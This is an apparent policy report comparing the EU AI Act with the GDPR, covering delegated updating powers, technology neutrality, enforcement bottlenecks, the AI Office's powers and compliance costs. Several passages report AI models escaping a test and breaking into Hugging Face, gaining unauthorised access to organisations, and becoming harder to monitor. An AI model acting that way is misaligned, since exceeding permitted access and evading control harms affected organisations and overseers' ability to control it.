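| Definitions, prohibitions and the eight high-risk areas | Parliament and Council | New law, which only the Commission can propose |

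Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if that use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Tenant-screening software could probably qualify, because one area concerns access to essential services. Companion chatbots would be harder to add, since none of the areas obviously covers them.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets lawmakers delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about border patrols at sea, the Court of Justice held that choices requiring a political weighing of conflicting interests are essential. It added that serious interference with fundamental rights may also require the legislature's involvement. The AI Act's definitions determine who must obey it, and its prohibitions remove products from the market, so both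 are likely to be essential.

The line isn't perfectly clear, because adding tenant screening to the high-risk list would burden a whole industry, which is also a political matter. But Parliament and the Council have already chosen the areas and the test for risk, and the Commission applies them. According to the IAPP article, businesses in the negotiations wanted the Commission to be able to update definitions, while civil society groups wanted it to be able to update prohibitions. Each side wanted flexibility where it expected to gain, which is a fairly good argument for leaving both definitions and prohibitions to elected lawmakers.

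So far the Commission has made little use of its power over the high-risk list. It must review the list and the prohibitions every year, and completed its first review in May 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on 3,791 incidents from an OECD database and 547 consultation responses. The Commission proposed no additions to the high-risk list, but found one possible gap in the prohibitions: systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The existing bans on manipulation didn't apply because these systems don't manipulate their victims.

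In this instance, new legislation, supposedly the slow route, was faster than the annual review, which came too late to influence the remedy. The incidents the review covered ended in May 2025, a year before its publication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on the AI Omnibus by 7 May 2026, thirteen days before the review appeared. The amendment added two prohibitions to close the gap, and they took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

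Most national governments that responded to the review thought it was too early to change anything, because authorities had not yet enforced the rules. That is reasonable, but it means that postponing the high-risk rules also postpones the evidence for updating them. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing law was probably sufficient and promised to monitor the issue. Two months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, though a ban based on the developer's intention might not have covered this.

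Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues argue in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act should at first serve as a framework for learning which measures work. Regulators would need newer evidence for this than the first review used. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the next broad reviews are not due until August 2028, for the eight high-risk areas, and August 2029, for the Act as a whole.

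Lawmakers had an unusually strong incentive to pass the AI Omnibus quickly, though. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started. An amendment without such a deadline would probably take longer.

Flexibility can also reduce what the Act requires. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2027 that limit certain duties for AI in regulated products where other product law protects people equally well. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these limits may not lower the overall level of protection. But manufacturers may have to wait until 2027 to learn which duties will apply to them in 2028.

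### Whether technology neutrality saved the GDPR

A technology-neutral law regulates what people do and the effects of their actions, without singling out particular techniques. Defenders of the GDPR often credit its long life to this neutrality. The principles of 1980 date from the age of mainframe computers, but 43 years later the Italian authority applied rules derived from them to ChatGPT within four months of its release, without having to wait for a new law.

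The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017), a year before the GDPR applied, that it was already a poor fit for big data, the analysis of very large datasets to find unexpected patterns. He gave four reasons:

- Purpose limitation doesn't suit an analyst who discovers a use only by exploring the data.
- Data minimisation conflicts with a method that depends on having a lot of data.
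- The restrictions on automated decisions discourage companies from acting on the results without human involvement.
- The special rules for sensitive data assume that it is separate from ordinary data, but an analyst may be able to infer an illness from someone's shopping.

Zarsky predicted that many of the GDPR's provisions would quickly become irrelevant, or else that companies would have to analyse data in inefficient ways.

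Nine years later, Zarsky's diagnosis has held up better than his predictions. Developers of language models do have the trouble he described with limits on the purpose and quantity of data use. But the GDPR neither became irrelevant to them, as OpenAI discovered in Italy, nor stopped them from training on the web. Regulators found a middle way by interpreting the existing law in Opinion 28/2024, which accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for training. The Commission's proposal to add an article on AI to the GDPR partly supports Zarsky's view, because a technology-neutral law that worked well for AI would hardly need one.

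The GDPR's long life is therefore weak evidence for technology-neutral wording. A law can also survive because judges and regulators keep reinterpreting words that no longer fit. Neutral wording can contain an assumption about technology that nobody notices until it fails. The GDPR assumes that an organisation knows why it is collecting data. The 2021 draft of the AI Act was neutral enough to cover many techniques, but it assumed that a system has an intended purpose. General-purpose models undermined both assumptions. Neutral wording helps much more when people find a new way to do a familiar thing, such as moving records from paper to a database, than when the activity itself is new.

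### Principles, updates and expiry dates

If the 2021 draft had set a broad principle, such as requiring every AI developer to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm, it would have covered ChatGPT from its first day, and lawmakers would not have needed to add a chapter in 2023. But developers would not have known which tests were enough, and might have learned only when a regulator fined one of them. The GDPR had the same drawback. Europe's data protection authorities took just over two years after ChatGPT's release to issue common guidance on training, and that guidance still leaves each case open. The AI Act's specific rules for general-purpose models began to apply two years and eight months after the release, about seven months later than the guidance.

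Quick updating gives companies clearer current rules but less assurance that those rules will last. A company that designs a product to stay off the high-risk list could later find that the list has been extended to cover it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) accepts that rules must be specific to mean anything and that the Act's updating mechanisms help, but warns that too much detail can become a trap as technology changes. Guidelines and codes are easier to revise because they are not binding in court, but that also makes them weaker. *Silicon Continent* complains of hundreds of pages that add ambiguity without binding anyone, which is too harsh on the guidelines for general-purpose models. Their threshold of 10²³ operations, though non-binding, is more useful to a developer than the statute's phrase "significant generality".

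A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. If the rules on high-risk systems had included one, lawmakers would have had to defend them again in light of newer technology. This option would reduce legal certainty the most. A hospital may not want to spend two years preparing for duties that could disappear in the third, and people could lose protection because negotiators missed a deadline. Lawmakers may also renew a law out of habit. The US Congress set Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance power from 2001, to expire at the end of 2005, but kept extending it before letting it lapse in 2020.

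The AI Act's one expiry date applies to the Commission's updating powers, not to the rules. Under Article 97, these powers last for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. If either did, the high-risk list and the compute threshold would stay fixed until lawmakers passed an amendment. An expiry date would make more sense on the threshold. If the figure lapsed every two years unless the Commission confirmed or replaced it, developers would face some uncertainty about a single number, but their duties would remain stable.

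The choice of legal technique may matter less than this comparison suggests. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in 2024. They broadly agreed that the durability of AI rules would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical detail. The panel was small, with at most two respondents from industry in either round, and the survey took place before any of the Act's duties applied. But the experts' conclusion fits the history of the GDPR, whose old principles affected ChatGPT only because an authority was prepared to use them.

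## The Irish bottleneck and the AI Office: does the AI Act repeat the GDPR's enforcement problems?

Complaints about the GDPR's enforcement mostly concern the one-stop shop, the rule that moved the Italian case against OpenAI to Dublin. The AI Act has no such rule. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Act could therefore repeat the GDPR's enforcement problems under one of these supervisors but not the other.

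### How the largest cases reached Ireland

Lawmakers created the GDPR's one-stop shop so that a company would not face 27 investigations, with different results, over one decision about all its European users. The lead authority, in the country of the company's main EU establishment, sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the EDPB votes on the dispute, and the lead authority must adopt a final decision in line with the result.

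Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, LinkedIn and TikTok all have their main establishment in Ireland. *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* (De Gregorio and Demková, 2025) lists forum shopping among the one-stop shop's failings, along with delays and bottlenecks. But forum shopping only partly explains why so many of these companies are in Ireland. Google opened its European headquarters in Dublin in 2003, fifteen years before the GDPR applied, and low corporate tax probably attracted most of the others more than the regulator did.

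Two complaints show how much the lead authority can matter. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb complained that Google and Facebook were forcing people to accept the use of their data. Google had not yet given its Irish subsidiary control over Europeans' data, so the French authority could act alone. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. The Facebook complaint went to Ireland and took more than four and a half years.

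*From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) describes the dispute behind that delay. Meta had put personalised advertising into its terms of service and argued that it needed people's data to perform its contract with them. The Irish authority accepted this argument in its draft decision. Other authorities objected that this "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument", and the EDPB overruled the Irish authority. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram.

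Even then, Meta switched to legitimate interests as its legal basis instead of asking for consent. The Norwegian authority used an emergency procedure to ban the advertising in Norway for three months. Meta began asking for consent in November 2023, after the EDPB extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

The comparison with France isn't perfect, because the French authority didn't need anyone else to agree to its decision and imposed a much smaller fine. But other large Irish cases also took years.

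| Irish case | Start | Decision | Duration | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp: information for users | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2 years 9 months | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram: legal basis for advertising | May 2018 | January 2023 | 4 years 7 months | €390 million |
| LinkedIn: legal basis for advertising | August 2018 | October 2024 | 6 years 2 months | €310 million |
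| TikTok: data transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 3 years 8 months | €530 million |

These are some of the largest cases, so they probably took longer than most.

### What the fines add up to

Wolff, Lehr and Yoo counted more than €4 billion in GDPR fines by June 2023, 86% of it against Meta, Google and Amazon. In January 2026, DLA Piper put the total since 2018 at about €7.1 billion. TikTok, LinkedIn and Uber received some of the largest fines between those dates, so the combined share of Meta, Google and Amazon has fallen, probably to between half and two-thirds.

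The Irish authority imposed about €4 billion of that total, more than all the others together, so it is hard to argue that Ireland doesn't fine technology companies. The better criticisms are that its cases take years and that other authorities sometimes had to push it. In the WhatsApp case, it proposed a fine of at most €50 million before the EDPB intervened. The Irish authority also can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. Meta and TikTok appealed against their largest fines, so most of the €4 billion was still unpaid at the start of 2026.

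The EU has tried to speed up these cases. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027, normally gives a lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The lead authority must share a summary of the main issues with the other authorities early, so that they can disagree before it has spent years investigating. The regulation also standardises what a complaint must contain and gives both sides the right to comment before a decision. Simple cases can follow a shorter procedure, and an authority can close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem.

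On this timetable, the draft decision on Facebook would have been due around August 2020 at the latest, but the Irish authority sent it in October 2021. The deadline would have been an improvement, but it doesn't cover the dispute between authorities that follows a draft. noyb also argued during the negotiations that the new procedure was so complicated that it could slow cases down. The regulation doesn't change how the lead authority is chosen, so the largest cases will keep going to the Irish authority.

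### Who supervises what under the AI Act

The AI Act makes each country's market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, responsible for AI systems on that country's market, wherever the provider has its headquarters. If a company in Dublin sells its tutoring program to schools in Italy, the Italian authority can investigate without waiting for an Irish one.

General-purpose models are the exception, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for them, through its AI Office. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, calls the arrangement a hybrid and contrasts it with the GDPR, which relies on cooperation between national authorities.

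The AI Omnibus moved more supervision to Brussels. The 2024 text already let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The Omnibus strengthened that role and, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), extended the AI Office's oversight to systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

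| Product | Who leads under the GDPR | Who enforces the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model | Irish authority | AI Office, for both the model and the chatbot |
| An AI system inside a very large platform based in Ireland | Irish authority | AI Office |
| A tutoring program that a small firm builds on a rented model | Authority of the school's country | National authorities where the firm sells it; AI Office for the model |
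| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The companies whose data protection cases go to the Irish authority in Dublin will therefore mostly answer to the AI Office in Brussels for their AI. This avoids the Irish bottleneck in the cases where it would have done the most harm. However, one product can now have two supervisors. If ChatGPT gives dangerous advice based on someone's medical history, the AI Office may examine the model's safety while the Irish authority examines how the medical history was used.

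### The national authorities

Suppose the Italian authority finds that the tutoring program holds back pupils with dyslexia. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, it can give the company at most 15 working days to correct the program. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the program from the Italian market and must tell the Commission and the other member states, which then have three months to object. If nobody objects, every member state must take suitable measures against the program. If someone does, the Commission has six months to decide whether the ban was justified.

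Under this procedure a slow authority can't hold up a fast one, as the Irish authority could under the GDPR, and a provider can't escape an investigation by moving its headquarters. The GDPR concentrated the largest cases in one country. The AI Act has no lead authority, so the more likely problems are that some countries will do nothing and that countries will reach different conclusions. Zhou expects the GDPR's problems to recur because both laws rely heavily on national authorities, but doesn't distinguish between these problems.

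Inaction by member states was the more obvious danger in 2026. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and name a single point of contact, the office that represents a country's supervisors to the Commission and the other member states. Marcelin found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of its eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

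The list made the delay look somewhat worse than it was, because several countries had chosen their authorities without appearing on it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, examined each country's laws and published this count on 17 June 2026:

| Progress | Number | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds of authority designated | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
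| One designated, or only a proposal or announcement | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| None designated | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The second kind of authority is the notifying authority, which approves notified bodies. Of the five most populous member states, only Italy had finished designating its authorities. Ireland was early this time. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had designated about 15 authorities by September 2025 and considered itself one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act.

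CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* seems to contradict these counts. The law firm based its number on a list of authorities that member states notified to the Commission. The list probably includes many general product inspectorates, few of which have ever examined an AI system, so its length is weak evidence of readiness.

The missing authorities matter more for the bans, which already apply, than for the postponed high-risk rules. In June 2026, an employee in Vienna whose employer used AI to read her emotions had no Austrian market surveillance authority to complain to, though the ban on this practice had applied since February 2025. The Commission can take member states that miss the deadline to court, but in August it only issued a reminder that enforcement depends on countries designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources.

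Even once every country has an authority, the authorities may disagree, because countries have given the role to different kinds of bodies, as the Future of Life Institute's table shows. An AI tutoring program would be overseen by the cybersecurity agency in Italy, the communications regulator in Lithuania and the Minister for Enterprise Development in Hungary. The Dutch government has proposed ten sectoral authorities, while Cyprus has given the whole job to one commissioner. A cybersecurity agency will probably be more practised at testing whether someone can break into the program than at judging whether it treats pupils fairly.

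The AI Act requires authorities to work independently and without bias, but Hungary's choice, a minister for business development, has an interest in attracting companies. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent of the government, so national enforcement of the AI Act may turn out weaker in this respect.

De Gregorio and Demková warn that companies may exploit differences between countries. A company has less to gain from this than under the GDPR, since choosing a lenient country to sell from doesn't protect it in a strict one, but it can still launch first where nobody is checking. The AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act, has only advisory powers, so it can't settle a disagreement as the EDPB can. The Commission can settle one when a country objects to another's ban, but nobody has an equivalent power when an authority fails to investigate.

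### What the Commission can do to a developer

For the first year of the rules for general-purpose models, the Commission could only ask developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has had these formal powers:

| Article | Power | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, through an interface or the source code | Documents aren't enough, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
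| 93 | Order a developer to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, a €15 million fine would be 30% of annual turnover, though fines have to be proportionate. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, without first proving that the model is dangerous.

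The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has revealed it. The AI Office can commission independent evaluations, including access to source code (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Article 93 doesn't make an evaluation a condition for a recall, but a recall without one would be hard to defend in court because the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure wasn't enough.

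Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period matters less than it might in a slower industry, because most developers have replaced their 2025 models.

In most cases, the Commission intends to talk to developers before using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss how a company manages its risks, as the "first tool of choice". The AI Office may use its formal powers if those talks aren't sufficient. Starting with talks is sensible where the correct precaution is uncertain, but critics blamed the Irish authority for a similar habit, because it often preferred long discussions with companies to sanctions.

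### The first requests

The AI Office acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission asked about safety, security and how the companies train their models, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many of the questions concerned copyright.

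Only 21 companies had signed the whole Code of Practice by September, so at least ten of the recipients had not. The AI Office is evidently not limiting itself to companies that volunteered for scrutiny. It did not write to every developer. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had already held close talks with some of them.

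Mätzler, whose company represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the change from the developers' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found supervision in the first year very cooperative. In its August requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had already written their documentation and either signed the Code or complied in another way. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

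*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) explains that such requests come before a possible formal investigation. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations. The questions covered the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient. Lawmakers made the requests compulsory for cases like this.

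In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The AI Office therefore faced similar failures at three leading developers within a few months, and any precedent it set with one would affect the others.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November it had not announced a fine or a recall.

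Three months is too short to call this slow. The Commission's DSA case against the social network X gives a rough idea of what to expect. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. That is faster than any of the Irish cases in the table above, though the decision covered only part of the investigation. If the AI Office took as long, it would reach a decision on the Hugging Face intrusion in the second half of 2028. By then the models involved would be two years old and might no longer be in use.

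### Thirty-six people

Central enforcement places responsibility on the AI Office, which needs enough staff to carry it out. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for all the office's staff who work on AI safety. With more than 30 companies answering its first requests, the unit has about one person per company.

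The headcount somewhat understates the AI Office's capacity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. But outside experts have other jobs, and officials still have to choose what to test, negotiate access and defend the results against a developer's lawyers.

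With too few staff, the AI Office would depend on what developers report about themselves. In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out in a letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

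The Irish authority had a similar shortage of staff in the GDPR's first years, when it faced some of the world's richest companies. Under the one-stop shop, staff at other countries' regulators could at least read its draft decisions and find mistakes. The AI Office can draw on money and expertise from the whole EU, but if it doesn't, no second regulator can make up for the shortage.

### A regulator that also makes policy

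The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes EU laws, negotiates trade agreements and promotes Europe's AI industry. The Commission's other political aims can therefore affect the Office's largest decisions. A data protection authority has none of these other roles, and the GDPR requires it to act with complete independence.

There are already signs of this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to increase regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical consequences. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The American government has retaliated over European technology rules. In December 2025, weeks after the fine against X, it barred Thierry Breton, the former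 commissioner who had overseen the DSA, from entering the United States. A commissioner considering a recall of an American model would have to expect similar retaliation.

Political control doesn't always make an enforcer lenient. The Commission has fined American companies billions of euros under competition law. It may find it easier than a small country would to confront a large developer that is one of that country's main employers and taxpayers. Legal independence doesn't guarantee strict enforcement either, since other authorities considered the Irish authority too mild despite its independence.

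A developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but people who think the Commission has done too little have far weaker options. The GDPR lets someone sue a data protection authority that ignores a complaint, and noyb has gone to court to make slow authorities act. De Gregorio and Demková note that the AI Act gives private parties fewer remedies. The AI Office has set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, but a person who reports a dangerous model has no clear right to a decision.

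The Facebook case ended as it did because noyb could complain, other authorities could object and the EDPB could overrule the lead authority. For general-purpose models, the Scientific Panel can issue an alert and the European Parliament can ask questions, but neither can force the Commission to open a case.

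## Draghi's criticism and the 2026 AI Omnibus: does the AI Act repeat the GDPR's costs and vagueness?

Privacy groups complain that the GDPR's enforcers are slow, while companies more often complain that compliance costs too much and that the rules are too vague to plan by. Former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president Mario Draghi made both of the companies' complaints about the GDPR and extended them to the AI Act.

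### Draghi's report and speech

In September 2024 Draghi published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report von der Leyen commissioned. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He praised the aims of the GDPR and the AI Act, but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI companies. He also criticised the extra duties for general-purpose models above a fixed compute threshold, which some leading models had already passed.

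He went further in a speech in Brussels a year later. According to the text in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. In the European Commission's transcript, he calls for "radical simplification" of the GDPR and of the "gold plating" that member states add to it. The GDPR leaves them some room for this, for example by letting each country set the age at which children may consent to online services between 13 and 16.

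Draghi was milder about the AI Act. He said the first bans had caused no major complications, and that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. He objected to the coming rules for high-risk systems, and Euronews reported that he wanted a pause while the EU assessed the drawbacks. More than 40 European chief executives had asked for the same thing. A Commission director then said a pause was "not on the table", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but the Commission proposed one two months later.

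### What the GDPR cost

The 20% figure comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024). They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR applied. The European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American ones. The economists then modelled how firms combine data with computing power, and calculated that data would have to become about 20% more expensive on average to cause cuts of that size.

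The figure is therefore an estimate from a model, not a price anyone paid. It also applies only to data, so it doesn't mean that firms' total costs rose by 20%. The study can't show how much of the missing data was useful. A shop that deletes the addresses of customers who last bought something ten years ago stores less data, as EU lawmakers intended, and may be no worse off. The economists also didn't measure what people gained from better privacy.

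In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that half as many new apps entered the store in the quarters after it began to apply. Developers can't predict which apps will become popular, so fewer new apps also mean fewer popular ones. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the GDPR reduced the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

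This study provides weaker evidence of causation than the cloud computing study. Developers sell most apps worldwide, so there was no unaffected group of apps to use as a comparison. Other changes at the time, such as Google's own removal of low-quality apps, could explain part of the fall. The number of exits is also a poor measure of how much users lost, since many apps in the store had hardly any users.

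*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States. After May 2018, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%, both relative to the United States. The data end in September 2018, about four months after the GDPR began to apply, so they can't show whether investors had left or were only waiting. An unusually good summer for American start-ups would also make the European figures look worse.

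Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that the GDPR imposed real costs in its first years, but they don't show whether the benefits justified them.

### Why the estimates transfer poorly to the AI Act

The GDPR binds almost every firm that holds personal data, including a bakery with a customer list. The AI Act's heavy duties bind companies that make or use high-risk systems, along with a fairly small number of model developers. In a 2023 study of the draft Act, the German organisation appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and couldn't tell for the other 40%.

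Suppose the Act raised the cost of each high-risk system by 20% and left all others unchanged. If the 106 systems initially cost the same, the average increase would be 3.6% if only the clearly high-risk systems were high-risk, and 11.6% if all the unclear ones were too. Either average would understate the increase for a company whose only product is high-risk, which would bear the full 20%.

The GDPR also makes data more expensive whatever a company uses them for, while the AI Act makes a company pay for tests and documents before it sells certain products. Draghi's 20% is therefore not an estimate of the AI Act's costs, and amending the Act would not reduce it. An AI developer that wants cheaper training data needs changes to the GDPR, such as those in the Data Omnibus.

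The funding study may apply best to the AI Act. In the summer of 2018 no authority had yet imposed a large GDPR fine, so investors were reacting mostly to what they feared. They could react to the Act the same way and avoid start-ups whose products turn out not to be high-risk.

### Four complaints about the AI Act

Economists can't measure the cost of the AI Act's high-risk rules as they measured the GDPR's, because the rules don't apply yet. The best substitute is to ask the companies that are preparing for them. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on 15 interviews held in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The sample included civil society groups and companies of various sizes in fields such as banking, health care and car manufacturing. A sample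 this small shows what kinds of problem exist, but not how common they are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work.

Most of the companies welcomed the AI Act's aims. Their complaints and those of the civil society groups match four common criticisms of both the AI Act and the GDPR: the costs fall hardest on small firms, the duties are too vague, firms largely assess themselves, and overlapping laws multiply the work.

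The AI Act and the GDPR both impose costs that don't shrink with company size. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Frey and Presidente (2022) estimated that the GDPR cut the profits of exposed companies by 8% on average, and those of small technology companies by almost twice as much. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

The AI Act has a similar effect through product law. It requires high-risk providers to have a quality management system, and a 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost a company between €193,000 and €330,000. If the tutoring company paid €300,000 and had 20 schools as customers, the system would cost €15,000 per school, compared with €150 for a competitor that paid the same amount and had 2,000 schools. The head of Zana Technologies, a health technology company, told Hacker and colleagues that a start-up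 in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer on its first day, along with its technical director. Another interviewee saw customers turning to large suppliers such as Microsoft because those suppliers seemed more likely to comply.

Both laws impose vague duties, using words such as "appropriate". The AI Act relies mainly on technical standards to clarify these words, but the European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The AI Act's vagueness should still be easier to fix than the GDPR's, because one good standard can answer a question for a whole industry.

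The risk tiers add further uncertainty. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that they couldn't work out whether their products were high-risk, although the answer affects their budgets, staffing and sales. Customers are uncertain too. Tiplu, a medical software company, has seen tenders that require a product to meet all legal requirements that may apply to it now or in future, which no supplier can honestly promise.

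Both laws largely rely on companies to assess their own compliance, but this approach comes from the accountability principle in the GDPR and from decades of product law in the AI Act. Of the AI Act's self-assessments, only the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must make, closely resembles a GDPR procedure.

Companies and civil society groups dislike self-assessment for opposite reasons. A company risks a fine if it misjudges its own product. One civil society interviewee thought the exemption for listed systems that perform only minor tasks looked like a loophole. Having an outside body check every high-risk system instead would cost small firms more, and Zana's head said the bodies that check medical devices were already overworked.

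In an October 2025 white paper based on the same interviews, Hacker and colleagues found that companies struggled most with overlaps between EU laws, and concluded that the AI Act "itself is not the main obstacle". The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. The software company SAP expected to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law.

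Sometimes the laws conflict. The AI Act permits emotion detection at work for medical or safety reasons, but the EU's directive on platform work has no matching exception. A delivery company whose app detected panic in a rider's voice so it could send help might comply with the AI Act but still break the directive.

These overlaps arose because lawmakers added a horizontal AI law to sectoral laws that already covered banks, cars and medical devices, so the AI Act didn't inherit them from the GDPR either. Draghi's complaint about gold plating concerned differences between countries. Despite the overlaps, SAP preferred one European AI law to 27 national ones.

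The overlap finding is plausible, but the choice of companies probably strengthened it. Existing rules already cover almost everything a bank does, while a start-up that makes hiring software is subject to fewer rules that the AI Act could overlap with, and may find the Act itself the larger burden.

### GDPR compliance as a head start

Google's former chief privacy officer expects some of the money companies spent on the GDPR to help them with the AI Act. Empion, a German recruitment technology company, told Hacker and colleagues that it had long treated documentation as part of good engineering. It suggested that authorities recognise GDPR certification under the AI Act, so companies don't have to prove the same thing twice.

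The AI Omnibus takes a small step in this direction. A deployer that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights may now refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy in the relevant parts. An employer using the hiring filter could reuse its description of whose data it processes and why.

Recognising a whole GDPR certificate under the AI Act would go too far, because the certificate may show that the employer stores applications securely and deletes them on time, but not how often the filter rejects a well-qualified applicant. Companies that are good at complying with the GDPR will therefore find the AI Act's paperwork familiar, but will still have to learn to test their systems.

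### What the AI Omnibus changed

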